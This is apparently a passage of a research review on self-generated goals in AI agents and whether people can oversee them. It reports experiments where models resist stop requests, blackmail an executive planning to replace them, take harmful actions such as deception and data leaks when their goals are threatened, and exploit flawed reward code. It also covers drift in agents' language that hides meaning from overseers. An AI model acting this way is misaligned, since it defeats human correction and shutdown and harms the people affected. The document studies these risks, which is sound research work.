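| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 ignored many real requests but almost no fake ones, while Gemini did the reverse. Sensible caution about who is asking therefore explains some of the apparent resistance, but not all of it. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished, though these may not be the real causes.

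One of the six requests resembles a veto, because the agent learns from it that the requesting team has cancelled the task. This request produced the fewest failures in all three collections, with a rate of 0.3% on SWE-chat, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. This is probably because the models mostly resist in order to finish a task, and cancelling the task removes that reason. If so, it may be easier to stop an agent by cancelling its goal than by interrupting it. But an agent that chose the goal itself might not accept that anyone else can cancel it.

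These trials measured only how models responded to a request, so an agent that manipulated people into never making one would get a perfect score. A model's agreement to stop also doesn't guarantee that its program ends. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one.

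### Threats to an agent's goals

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 simulated office scenarios, where each model came across a threat and an opportunity to respond harmfully. Some threats involved shutdown, and others involved a new directive that conflicted with the agent's original goal. Across all scenarios, the rate of harmful action ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

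Threats to the agent's survival or its goals tended to produce more harm than threats to its tools or resources, though each type had only seven scenarios. Gemini's rate of harmful acts was about 35% with only the threat or only the opportunity, and 0.3% with neither. The harmful acts included many kinds of deception and sabotage, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would resist a change of goal.

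Nearly all of these tests assign the agent its goal. Biyani and colleagues say their results don't show how models behave when pursuing goals from other sources, and they propose testing models that choose their own. A 2025 Anthropic experiment came closer by giving models the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Most models still blackmailed the executive when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. Some reasoned that their removal must be bad for the company, and others distrusted the description of the replacement. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. These models hadn't chosen a goal either, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would defend a goal it had chosen.

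## Experiments comparing fixed goal grammars with free goal generation

People can veto an agent's goals most easily when they know in advance which goals it can state. A fixed goal grammar, a set of words and combination rules that defines every possible goal, lets them list, test and forbid goals before training starts. But the agent can never aim at anything the grammar leaves out. An agent that generates goals freely, in ordinary language or code, can set goals nobody listed, so people can't check them all beforehand.

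### How a small grammar outgrows inspection

Suppose a kitchen grammar has 5 verbs and 20 objects. That gives 100 simple goals, such as "heat the oil" and "pour the water". If the agent can also join two different goals with "and", and their order doesn't matter, that adds 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 goals, for a total of 5,050. At ten seconds each, a person could read the simple goals in 17 minutes but would need 14 hours for the whole list. Joining three goals adds 161,700 more, which would take about 11 weeks of full-time reading.

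A computer can still check all of these goals almost instantly, because they are built from the same parts. If four of the objects are flammable, the rule "never heat a flammable object" removes 4 simple goals and 390 pairs. Rules can also forbid combinations. A person might allow heating oil and pouring water separately but forbid the pair, because water can make hot oil flare up. People can know that a rule applies to every goal without reading the whole list. But a rule can't prevent a danger that nobody thought of, or one that comes from how the agent carries out a permitted goal.

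### Recombining known phrases

IMAGINE, the agent that learns from a simulated companion's descriptions, invents goals but stays close to a fixed grammar. Colas and colleagues placed it in a two-dimensional world with 32 types of object, where it can move, grasp objects, and make animals or plants grow by bringing them supplies. A grammar built on the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" produces sentences describing all 256 achievable goals. The companion never uses some of these sentences, including all those about growing plants.

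To invent a goal, the agent looks for known sentences that differ by one word. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it concludes that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Agents that imagined goals this way succeeded in 76% of attempts at the withheld goals, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. Practice helped them correct wrong guesses. At first they brought plants food as often as water, since animals accept both. Only water makes plants grow, and the reward function scored attempts accordingly, so the agents learned to bring water more often.

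Only 45% of the imagined goals were achievable. The rest were meaningless or impossible, such as "grow red lamp", but the agent still tried to grow furniture. When Colas and colleagues lowered the share of achievable goals further, imagination no longer gave a significant advantage on the withheld goals.

Sigaud and colleagues point out that IMAGINE can generate goals its tutor never mentioned, even though it learns only simplified, pattern-based sentences. An inspector who knows the tutor's sentences could still predict every goal the agent could imagine, because swapping words between sentences never adds a new word. Colas and colleagues list all the imaginable goals in their supplementary material.

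### Fourteen goals against fifty thousand

Having more goals can also make learning harder. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a text-based kitchen with simulated physics. Each goal was a phrase that should appear in the description of the room, such as "a substance called water". A simulated companion pointed out everything one agent achieved, but for another agent it pointed out only achievements among 14 goals leading up to freezing and boiling water.

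The first agent scored about 72 on the 14 goals. The second collected around 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers, and scored 0. Its memory held so many irrelevant examples that it rarely practised with the useful ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers stopped the second agent after half as many steps and scored it only on the 14 chosen goals, when it may have become good at some of the others.

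Teodorescu and colleagues also gave an agent the 14 goals mixed with 100 impossible ones about made-up substances, while the companion still pointed out only the useful achievements. The agent scored 68, not significantly different from 72, so it could handle many useless goals as long as the feedback stayed selective. A short list can therefore help with both control and learning if people already know which goals matter.

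### Letting a language model write the goals

LMA3, the text-kitchen agent described earlier, has no such list. It can pursue any goal that its language model, an early version of ChatGPT, can generate as text.

To test whether this freedom still produced ordinary kitchen skills, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals by hand. They combined types of action with objects, as in "slice the red apple" and "open the dishwasher", and added the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. LMA3 never saw these goals, while a comparison agent trained on exactly this list and used a program that detected success without error.

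LMA3 learned to reach many of the 69 goals on request. After training, the researchers ran the error-free detector over its stored command sequences, which covered 98% of the goals, compared with 100% for the comparison agent. Free generation therefore barely reduced LMA3's coverage of the goals people had listed. But LMA3 sometimes stored a sequence that reached one of these goals without labelling it as that goal, so someone who searched its goal list could wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill.

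LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. This figure counts different wordings separately, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple". It also includes some false claims of success, since the model's success check was wrong about 9% of the time. The number of different behaviours is therefore unknown and probably much smaller. Each run found goals that no other run did, so reading the goals from a trial run doesn't reveal everything the next run will pursue.

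A small change to the relabeler's prompt had a much larger effect than adding the goal generator. The prompt originally contained 11 simple sample descriptions, such as "roast a white onion". Colas and colleagues replaced them with 11 more elaborate ones, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient" and "use the oven for the second time", and changed the accompanying reasoning to match. The number of distinct goals and the share that combined several actions rose sharply, but the use of category words such as "ingredient" rose only slightly.

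Part of this increase probably comes from joining actions with "and", which also turns a short list of actions into a long list of goals in the small grammar. Editing 11 examples is far easier than editing 9,000 goals, but less precise, because nobody could list in advance the goals the new examples would add.

The generator's more complex goals were surprisingly similar. All involved preparing a recipe, with variations such as making it vegetarian or colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the small kitchen, which has seven ingredients and four tools. The language model's biases may also have contributed, but an experiment with one kitchen and one model can't separate the two causes.

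No experiment has compared IMAGINE and LMA3 in the same environment. Colas and colleagues argue that in LMA3's kitchen environment, IMAGINE's word-swapping would produce only nonsense or goals already among the 69 goals. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Writing each task as a program

Checking success with a program makes the criterion explicit, whereas nobody can know in advance exactly what a language model judge will accept. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to describe a new task and then write Python code for it. The code creates the simulated world, calculates the reward and separately checks for success. If the code produces an error, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it. The model then compares the task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. A simulated robot with six possible actions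 trains on the remaining tasks.

In a run of 200 rounds without training, the tasks came to include football, deliveries and a search for a person in a two-storey building. In one shorter run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. The system also adapted to failures. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks.

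A programmer can find flaws in a task by reading its code, as one example from the longer run shows. According to the task description, the robot must clear a construction site by putting bricks, metal and wood in the correct bins, carrying one piece at a time. But in the code, each bin is a solid block, and a piece that the robot has touched counts as placed as soon as it touches the right block. The code also doesn't enforce the limit of one piece at a time. A robot could therefore push everything against the outside of the bins, return to its starting point and pass. The success check uses the same record of placed pieces as the reward, so it would also count these pieces as placed. No robot trained on this task, so it is unclear whether one would have exploited the flaw.

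Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the results of the tasks that robots did train on. Their judgements matched the success checks 72.7% of the time, so an exact criterion can still be the wrong one.

Faldor and colleagues suggest that a future version could write any code, including code that downloads and modifies simulators. This would allow many more tasks but remove the fixed simulator that currently limits what a task can involve.

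### Evolving a population of goals

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a Google DeepMind system that evolves many reward programs at once. They tested it in simulation on a card table, a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called Cheetah. Each goal is a Python function that scores every step, and the system trains a separate policy from scratch for each new goal.

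A language model produces the new goals in two separately prompted roles, a planner and a mutator. The planner receives the surviving reward programs, the scores of all the policies, and measures of the population's quality and diversity. It decides how many goals to add, chooses up to three existing goals as parents for each, and writes a hint. For example, its instructions call for more radical changes when the policies perform well but behave too much alike. The mutator then turns the hint and the parents' code into a new reward function. The system checks the function's syntax and runs it in a sandbox, where faulty code can't affect anything else. If the function fails, the mutator gets up to three more attempts.

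After training, the system scores every policy under every reward function. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Policy | Ascending cards | Consecutive cards | Three of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ascending cards | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on consecutive cards | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Trained on three of a kind | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Random moves | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A goal survives if the policy trained on it gets the highest score under that goal and beats random moves. Here "ascending cards" is removed because its own policy scores 8 and the policy trained on consecutive cards scores 9, since a run such as 3, 4, 5 is also ascending. In one real run, a policy trained on an arithmetic goal displaced the specialists for four other goals, including ascending and consecutive cards. Removing a goal this way doesn't remove the skill. In the example, the remaining policy can still put cards in ascending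 order, although no surviving program specifies that goal.

The system also uses the table of scores to measure diversity. It rescales each column to a range of 0 to 1, then compares the policies' rows. Diversity is 0 if all the policies have the same pattern of scores, and 1 if no two policies score above zero on the same goal. The final populations averaged 0.38 across the four environments. This was 1.8 times the diversity of a version without the planner, and 2.5 times that of a version that wrote each goal without a planner or parents.

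These gains come from only three runs per environment, and each method's diversity was measured on the goals it had invented. A separate test avoids the second problem by using ten card tasks that Bolouri and colleagues chose before evolution began. They took 15 policies from each method and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using Habitats policies had a win rate of 62% against agents trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, with ties counting as half a win. Controllers using the other two methods' policies reached 53% and 47%. This suggests that the extra variety is useful, at least for card tasks. But all three methods generate programs freely, so the test measures the benefit of planning and doesn't compare free generation with a fixed grammar.

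The choice of language model also affected the diversity of goals. At the card table, the strongest model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, produced 62% more diversity than the default, Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini 3.8 Flash produced less. A developer could therefore change the range of goals considerably by switching models, without changing any rule that an inspector had approved.

None of the automatic checks test whether anyone wants the goal. Validation confirms that the code runs, and the survival rule selects for goals that a policy can learn. One goal rewarded the cart for moving while the pole hung straight down, which the standard balancing task treats as failure. That is harmless in a simulation, but a harmful goal could pass the same checks.

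Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside controlled simulations, automated goal generation could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or reduce human oversight. For real-world use, they call for sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and undo its changes. If an agent trains in the real world, approval before deployment might come too late, because the agent could do damage while learning. A person would then have to approve each reward program before training on it begins.

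### What an overseer can check, and when

The format of the goals determines which checks are possible at each stage:

| Goal format | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grammar | Apply rules to every possible goal | Reject anything outside the grammar and count how often the agent picks each goal | Test all the goals or a random sample of them |
| Free sentences | Review the prompts, the model and the available actions | Read or classify each new goal as it appears | Search the stored goals and test for skills they don't name |
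| Free programs | Review the same things, plus what the code can access | Read each program and try it on staged scenes | Score every policy under any reward function, including one written by a person |

People can't list freely generated goals in advance, but they can still list the actions an agent can take. LMA3 has 143 possible commands and the OMNI-EPIC robot has six actions, and neither agent can act outside its set, whatever its goal. A fixed set of actions does little to restrict an agent that writes its own code, however.

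If a goal is written as a program, an inspector can test it before an agent trains on it. In the construction site example, the inspector could place a brick against the outside of a bin and see whether the code counts it as placed. However, such tests cover only the scenes that someone thinks to stage, and no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. Restricting the code to a fixed set of building blocks would make some rule-based checks possible again, but the agent would lose the ability to express some goals.

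After training, a person could add a column of their own to the Habitats table, such as a score for discarding cards as fast as possible, and see which policies do well on it. This could reveal skills that no surviving goal covers, much as the detector for the 69 kitchen goals found skills that LMA3 had not labelled. This test would still depend on people thinking of the right skills to look for.

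## Evidence on whether language models propose goals close to human values

When an agent writes its goals freely, people can't approve them all beforehand, so much depends on the language model that proposes them. One reason for optimism is that these models learned from human writing. People write about what they find sensible, worthwhile and right, so a model that learned to predict their writing should propose goals that people might also propose. An agent that takes its goals from such a model should then stay near human values even when nobody checks them. This argument relies on the model having a good prior, which is the researchers' term for the tendencies it brings from its training.

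Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a language model "will simply not make" unethical continuations of a text. The model generates probable continuations, and unethical ones are improbable because people mostly write what their readers will accept. In his example, a model will complete "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" and not with "OK".

The argument combines three claims: the goals a model proposes are plausible, interesting, and good. A plausible goal makes sense in the situation. An interesting goal is worth learning and isn't something the agent can already do. A good goal is one people would want the agent to achieve. For a household robot, wiping the same table for the tenth time is plausible and good but no longer interesting. Reading the letters on the counter is plausible and would teach the robot a lot, but it isn't good because it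 invades someone's privacy.

Human writing also includes thrillers, scams and war plans, and a model can continue those too. Which continuation is probable depends on the kind of text the prompt resembles. Heylighen assumes that most authors follow conventional norms, but he also wants guardrails, because a model might take unethical steps towards a harmless goal. For example, it might try to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss.

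### Three game-playing agents from 2023

The early evidence comes from games and mostly concerns whether goals are plausible and interesting. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tested an agent called ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They added actions such as "eat zombie" so that the agent could attempt nonsense. They gave OpenAI's Codex model a description of the agent's surroundings and asked, "What do you do?" The agent earned a reward whenever a description of what it had just done was close enough in meaning to one of Codex's suggestions.

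| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

About two-thirds of the language model's suggestions were sensible. Goals that went against common sense made up a sixth of the suggestions but almost a third of the goals that earned a reward, because the game filtered out goals the agent couldn't achieve. Counting what a model proposes can therefore make the goals the agent practises look more sensible than they are.

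The suggestions still helped ELLM, which unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, while agents that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three. An agent that received exact rewards for every sensible goal unlocked about nine. But Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill.

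An agent that follows learning progress alone can spend forever on small variations, such as new arrangements of the same silverware. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) therefore asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplied the weight of the boring ones by 0.001. Their version of Crafter had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed.

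Over ten runs, agents that picked tasks at random typically learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks. Agents guided by learning progress learned 9, and those that also used a language model's judgement learned 14. In a simulated kitchen, agents learned 13 tasks when GPT-4 invented the tasks, and 2 when they were guided by learning progress on randomly generated tasks.

The model's judgements worked almost as well as labels supplied by the researchers. However, the researchers mostly treated "boring" as meaning "repetitive", and people rarely disagree about whether "collect seven wood" repeats "collect six wood". A harmful task can be completely new, so this test can't distinguish interesting goals from good ones.

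In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose tasks in Minecraft, write programs to carry them out and check whether the programs had worked. The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents, and made a diamond tool in one of three runs. The researchers, not GPT-4, chose the overall aim. They prompted it to discover as many diverse things as possible and to avoid tasks that were still too hard. Some sensible goals in Minecraft, such as fighting zombies, are harmless only because nobody real gets hurt.

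The models used in all three agents are now far out of date. Du and colleagues found that larger models made much better suggestions, so a current model would probably propose fewer goals such as eating a zombie. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated these experiments with a 2026 model. Even a perfect score would support only the claims that the goals are plausible and interesting, because an agent in these games could do almost nothing that people would object to.

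### How learning can overpower a prior

In all three systems, the language model itself stayed the same while the agent learned. Designers could instead train the model to propose more useful goals, where usefulness might mean learning progress or success on later tasks. To stop it from drifting too far, they would commonly add a penalty for leaving the prior. Let *p*(*g*) be the prior probability of goal *g*, *q*(*g*) its probability after training, and *u*(*g*) its usefulness. Training then tries to maximise

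Σ *q*(*g*) *u*(*g*) − *b* Σ *q*(*g*) ln(*q*(*g*)/*p*(*g*))

The first sum is the average usefulness of the proposed goals. The second measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the prior, and *b* sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one goal to another can't improve the total. This requires *u*(*g*) − *b* ln(*q*(*g*)/*p*(*g*)) to have the same value for every goal, which gives

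*q*(*g*) = *p*(*g*) × exp(*u*(*g*)/*b*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each goal's prior probability by exp(*u*/*b*), apart from this rescaling.

Suppose one kind of goal is harmful and has a prior probability of 0.001, so the odds against it are 999 to 1. If every goal of this kind is more useful than the rest by *d*, training multiplies the odds of this kind by exp(*d*/*b*). The odds become even when exp(*d*/*b*) = 999, or when *d* is about 6.9 times *b*.

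| Advantage in usefulness | Share of proposals after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2.3*b* | 1% |
| 4.6*b* | 9% |
| 6.9*b* | 50% |
| 9.2*b* | 91% |

Because the effect is exponential, rarity protects less than one might expect. A harmful kind of goal with a prior probability of one in a million needs an advantage of 13.8*b* to reach even odds, only twice what a kind with a prior of one in a thousand needs. The strength of the penalty, *b*, matters more. If usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and *b* is 0.1, the advantage can be as large as 10*b*, enough for the one-in-a-thousand kind to make up most proposals. If *b* is 0.2, the advantage can't exceed 5*b*, and that kind stays below 13% of proposals.

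The formula does not itself make harmful goals more useful. If usefulness is measured by human approval, multiplying by it makes harmful goals rarer than they were in the prior. The danger comes from scores that measure something else. A score for learning progress, for example, might reward an agent for reading private letters because they contain a lot to learn. The formula also describes the end point of training, and real training may stop well before it.

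Scores meant to capture human approval can also fail. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges on 150 comparisons where length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 agreed with the correct preference only 54% of the time, or 75% when given explicit criteria. A goal generator trained on such a judge's scores might learn to make its proposals sound good.

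Selection can overpower a prior even without training. If an agent asks for 1,000 proposals and keeps the most useful one, a kind of goal with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. If that kind is always the most useful when it appears, the agent picks it 63% of the time. A separate model could veto it, as OMNI's judge of interest holds back boring tasks. But Zhang and colleagues expect that a generator trained to score well with their judge would eventually find its weaknesses, and they suggest updating the judge with new human feedback.

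### A model that set its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained a model in this more worrying way. The model both proposed programming problems and learned to solve them, without any problems written by people. A computer ran the code to check the answers. The model received no reward for proposing problems that it always or never solved, so it had to keep finding problems of suitable difficulty.

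During training, a version built on a small Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Yu and colleagues cite this as a potentially unsafe pattern of reasoning that further training could amplify. The model was designing a deliberately baffling puzzle at the time, so the sentence may have been a boast about the puzzle rather than a plan against people. The check on the code wouldn't have penalised it in either case. One passage can't show that training made such reasoning more common, which researchers could only test by counting similar passages before and after training.

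*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) later studied the method on two Qwen coding models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. As training went on, the proposed problems became harder and the models' outputs became less varied. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given only a few attempts at each, but did no better when given many. Training apparently made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

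Chae and colleagues also argue that this kind of training can't reach solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. The same is true of the formula above, since zero times any number is zero. This limit offers little reassurance about values, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence, including alarming ones. Chae and colleagues measured difficulty and accuracy but not safety, so their study doesn't show whether the boast was a fluke.

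### What agents do without a task

A more direct way to examine a model's prior is to give an agent no task and watch what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agents could store notes between cycles and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly.

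In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent running on o3 studied ant colonies, invented a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent, for example, incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the other seven, the agent philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time and Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time, while Grok 4 did something different in each run.

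The prompt probably influenced these choices. It told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that it existed in cycles, and that its final response in each cycle was a private note to itself, which made its own existence an obvious subject to think about. Szeider didn't try other prompts, so the experiment can't separate the model's own tendencies from the effect of the wording. The operator's replies also influenced the agents. One Opus agent began writing about how limits create meaning after the operator mentioned being mortal. The settings also kept randomness low, which would make repeated runs of one model more alike.

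No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond its session. This is mildly encouraging, but the agents could do little except write notes and messages, so they had few chances to do harm. Their goals were plausible and often interesting, but this doesn't establish whether they would also have been good in a setting with money, private files or other people. Agents on Cloos and colleagues' simulated island had more to do, but the setting was similarly harmless.

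Newer models also propose markedly different queries. Yu and colleagues had several models, including DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2, generate 1,000 queries each without any examples. On a measure that roughly counts distinct kinds of query, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. Adding a pool of 175 example instructions to the prompt raised the score to 29.1, so a small amount of data chosen by people can considerably change what models propose.

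Models trained on similar human writing still propose different things, which suggests that each company's choice of data and later training also matter. The language-model prior a designer relies on therefore depends on which model they use.

### Judging an action and taking it

Completing a sentence about killing shows that a model can state a moral judgement, but an agent also has to act on it. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in scenarios where nobody asked for anything harmful. In one, a hospital agent summarises patient records while an ambulance is on its way and a doctor is pressing for the next summary. The agent can use its ordinary tool or save time by sending the records to an outside service. Each scenario included at least one safe way to deal with the problem.

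On average, the agents took a harmful action in 20.9% of the scenarios. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 10.7%, and Qwen3 1.7B the highest, at 25.6%. By type of harm, the rate was 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data, 37.0% for deception and 0.3% for blackmail. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety policies and training data clearly condemn blackmail, while a privacy breach often looks like ordinary work under pressure. In 16 of the 20 harmful runs they read closely, the agent had recognised the competing values but put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety.

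They also compared judgement with action, using GPT-4.1:

| What GPT-4.1 had to do | Harmful option approved or taken |
|---|---|
| Say whether the harmful action was ethical | 3.25% |
| Choose between the harmful action and a safe one | 13.5% |
| Act as the agent, with tools and a situation to resolve | 20% |

This is a serious problem for Heylighen's argument, because his example resembles the first row, while an agent that pursues goals resembles the third. Training on human text may have given the model the right opinion without making it act on it.

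The researchers built a temptation into every scenario, so the 20.9% figure doesn't estimate how often agents do harm in everyday use. The results were also judged by a language model that knew which harmful action to look for, although people agreed with its verdicts in 87% of a sample of 60. Finally, the agents had assigned roles, and an agent that chooses its own goals might face fewer deadlines or might choose goals that create new temptations.

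Better models may narrow the gap between judgement and action. When Qwen3 models solved the problem, the larger ones used harmful means less often than most of the smaller ones. Instructions helped less. Telling GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour reduced its rate of using harmful means only from 20% to 17%, because the instruction prevented some harmful actions but led to others. Giving it a risk-averse character also brought the rate to 17%, while a risk-tolerant one raised it to about 26%. A goal generator's prompt could unintentionally have similar effects.

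### Whose values the text reflects

Even a model that acted on everything it had learned would need some way to settle disagreements between people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. More capable models chose more consistently, as if they ranked the outcomes on a single scale. Some rankings would offend most people, including one that valued lives in some countries above those in others. If such preferences are real and stable, they might also influence the goals a model proposes.

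Critics doubt that answers to such questions reveal stable values. A forced choice can suggest a preference that doesn't exist, because a model that considers two lives equal still has to name one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values models express can change with the format of the question. The gap between judgement and action in *The Shadow Self* also suggests that a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

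People also disagree about much smaller matters, such as where household objects belong. Du and colleagues tested ELLM in a simulated house too, where the agent had to move misplaced objects to the places a group of people had chosen for them. Across four scenes, the language model rejected wrong places at least 87% of the time but recognised between 50% and 87.5% of the right ones. Some of its supposed mistakes were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living room table. There was no single correct answer for the model to learn, and a household using such an agent might have disagreed with both the model and the group.

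Heylighen stresses that people can state only a small part of what they value, and that the rest remains in intuitions and feelings. He thinks models pick up much of this from the choices authors make when they write. That may work for values that many authors share. But a robot can't learn from general text that a particular family wants a certain drawer left shut, so someone in that family has to tell it.

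## Experiments on whether goal descriptions stay readable

People can judge the goals a language model proposes only while they can read them, and further training can change how an agent uses words. Suppose a kitchen agent starts with the goal "slice the potato and fry it". Its later goals could become unreadable in three ways. The grammar can break down, as in "potato potato fry slice slice". The sentence can stay grammatical while its words change meaning, so that "wash the potato" now makes the agent fry it. Or the words can keep their meaning while the goal becomes too abstract or too long to judge. People can't tell from "Complete the usual evening preparation" whether the agent will use hot oil, and few would read a 2,000-word list of hand movements to check.

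Changed meanings are the most dangerous for oversight because the goal looks harmless, whereas readers can at least see that something is wrong when the grammar is broken. A person who vetoes every goal containing "fry" would let "wash the potato" through, even if the agent now uses "wash" to mean "fry".

### Why words drift

Language drift can occur when training rewards success at a task but not readable language. Suppose one component names a goal, another carries it out, and both earn reward when a potato ends up as the first component intended. If both swap the meanings of "wash" and "fry", the reward stays the same because every potato still ends up as intended, so training does not correct the swap. Some changes may even raise the reward. For example, the component that names the goal may drop small words such as "the" and "to", which often add little that helps with the task.

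In an early example, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent knew only what the items were worth to itself. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised bargaining for a higher score. When both agents kept learning, they diverged from human language. To prevent this, the researchers stopped one agent from learning and gave the other one update to imitate human dialogue after every four updates to raise its score.

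The resulting agents wrote mostly fluent English, but some words didn't always have their usual meaning. The agents that bargained hardest often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, possibly because human dialogues tended to end soon after those words. The frozen partner was also a poor substitute for a person. These agents reached a deal with it in 94% of dialogues but with people in only 57%, because people were more willing to walk away.

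### Translation through a language nobody checks

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift more directly. One agent translated French picture captions into English, and another translated that English into German. Both agents first learned from human translations, then trained together to improve the German, while nothing scored the English. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

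| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no check on the English | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus a reward for English that fits the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without a check, the German gained 8 points and the English lost 15. One English message left out the old man in the picture and repeated "table" several times, yet the German translator wrote a nearly correct sentence about an old man. Some words also changed meaning. One pair used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child", although no training text linked the two.

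The reward for probable English came from a language model trained on ordinary text. This reward fixed much of the grammar, but a sentence can be good English and still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message about two elephants and a lion that comes out as "democracy is a political system". The picture-based reward addresses this by favouring English that helps another model find the right image.

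Both rewards also improved the German, so readability and success didn't conflict in this game. But the training data needed a matching picture for every caption. A kitchen agent could compare "slice the potato" with an image of the result, but no single image shows whether it has achieved "get better at planning meals".

### When the sentence is fine but the meaning isn't

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had one agent describe a picture so that a listener could pick it out from a pair. They distinguished structural drift, which damages grammar, from semantic drift, which breaks the link between words and the things they describe. They also identified pragmatic drift, in which a person and the trained listener interpret the same message differently.

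On difficult pairs, a speaker trained only on its partner's success reached 98% accuracy with that partner but 50% with people, which is no better than guessing. Another speaker, which learned to write human-like captions before training for success, reached 62% with people. Adding a penalty for departing from its original language raised this to 69%. A caption writer with no training on the game reached 78%, so the penalty recovered only part of the accuracy lost during that training.

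A better remedy was to freeze the caption writer, have it produce 20 candidates and train a separate component to choose among them. People then succeeded 86% of the time. But the system can use only the sentences that the frozen writer proposes, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general language model whose proposals may not fit the situation. Freezing the writer also did not keep every word's meaning fixed, and one version of the system came to use "tree" for the ground.

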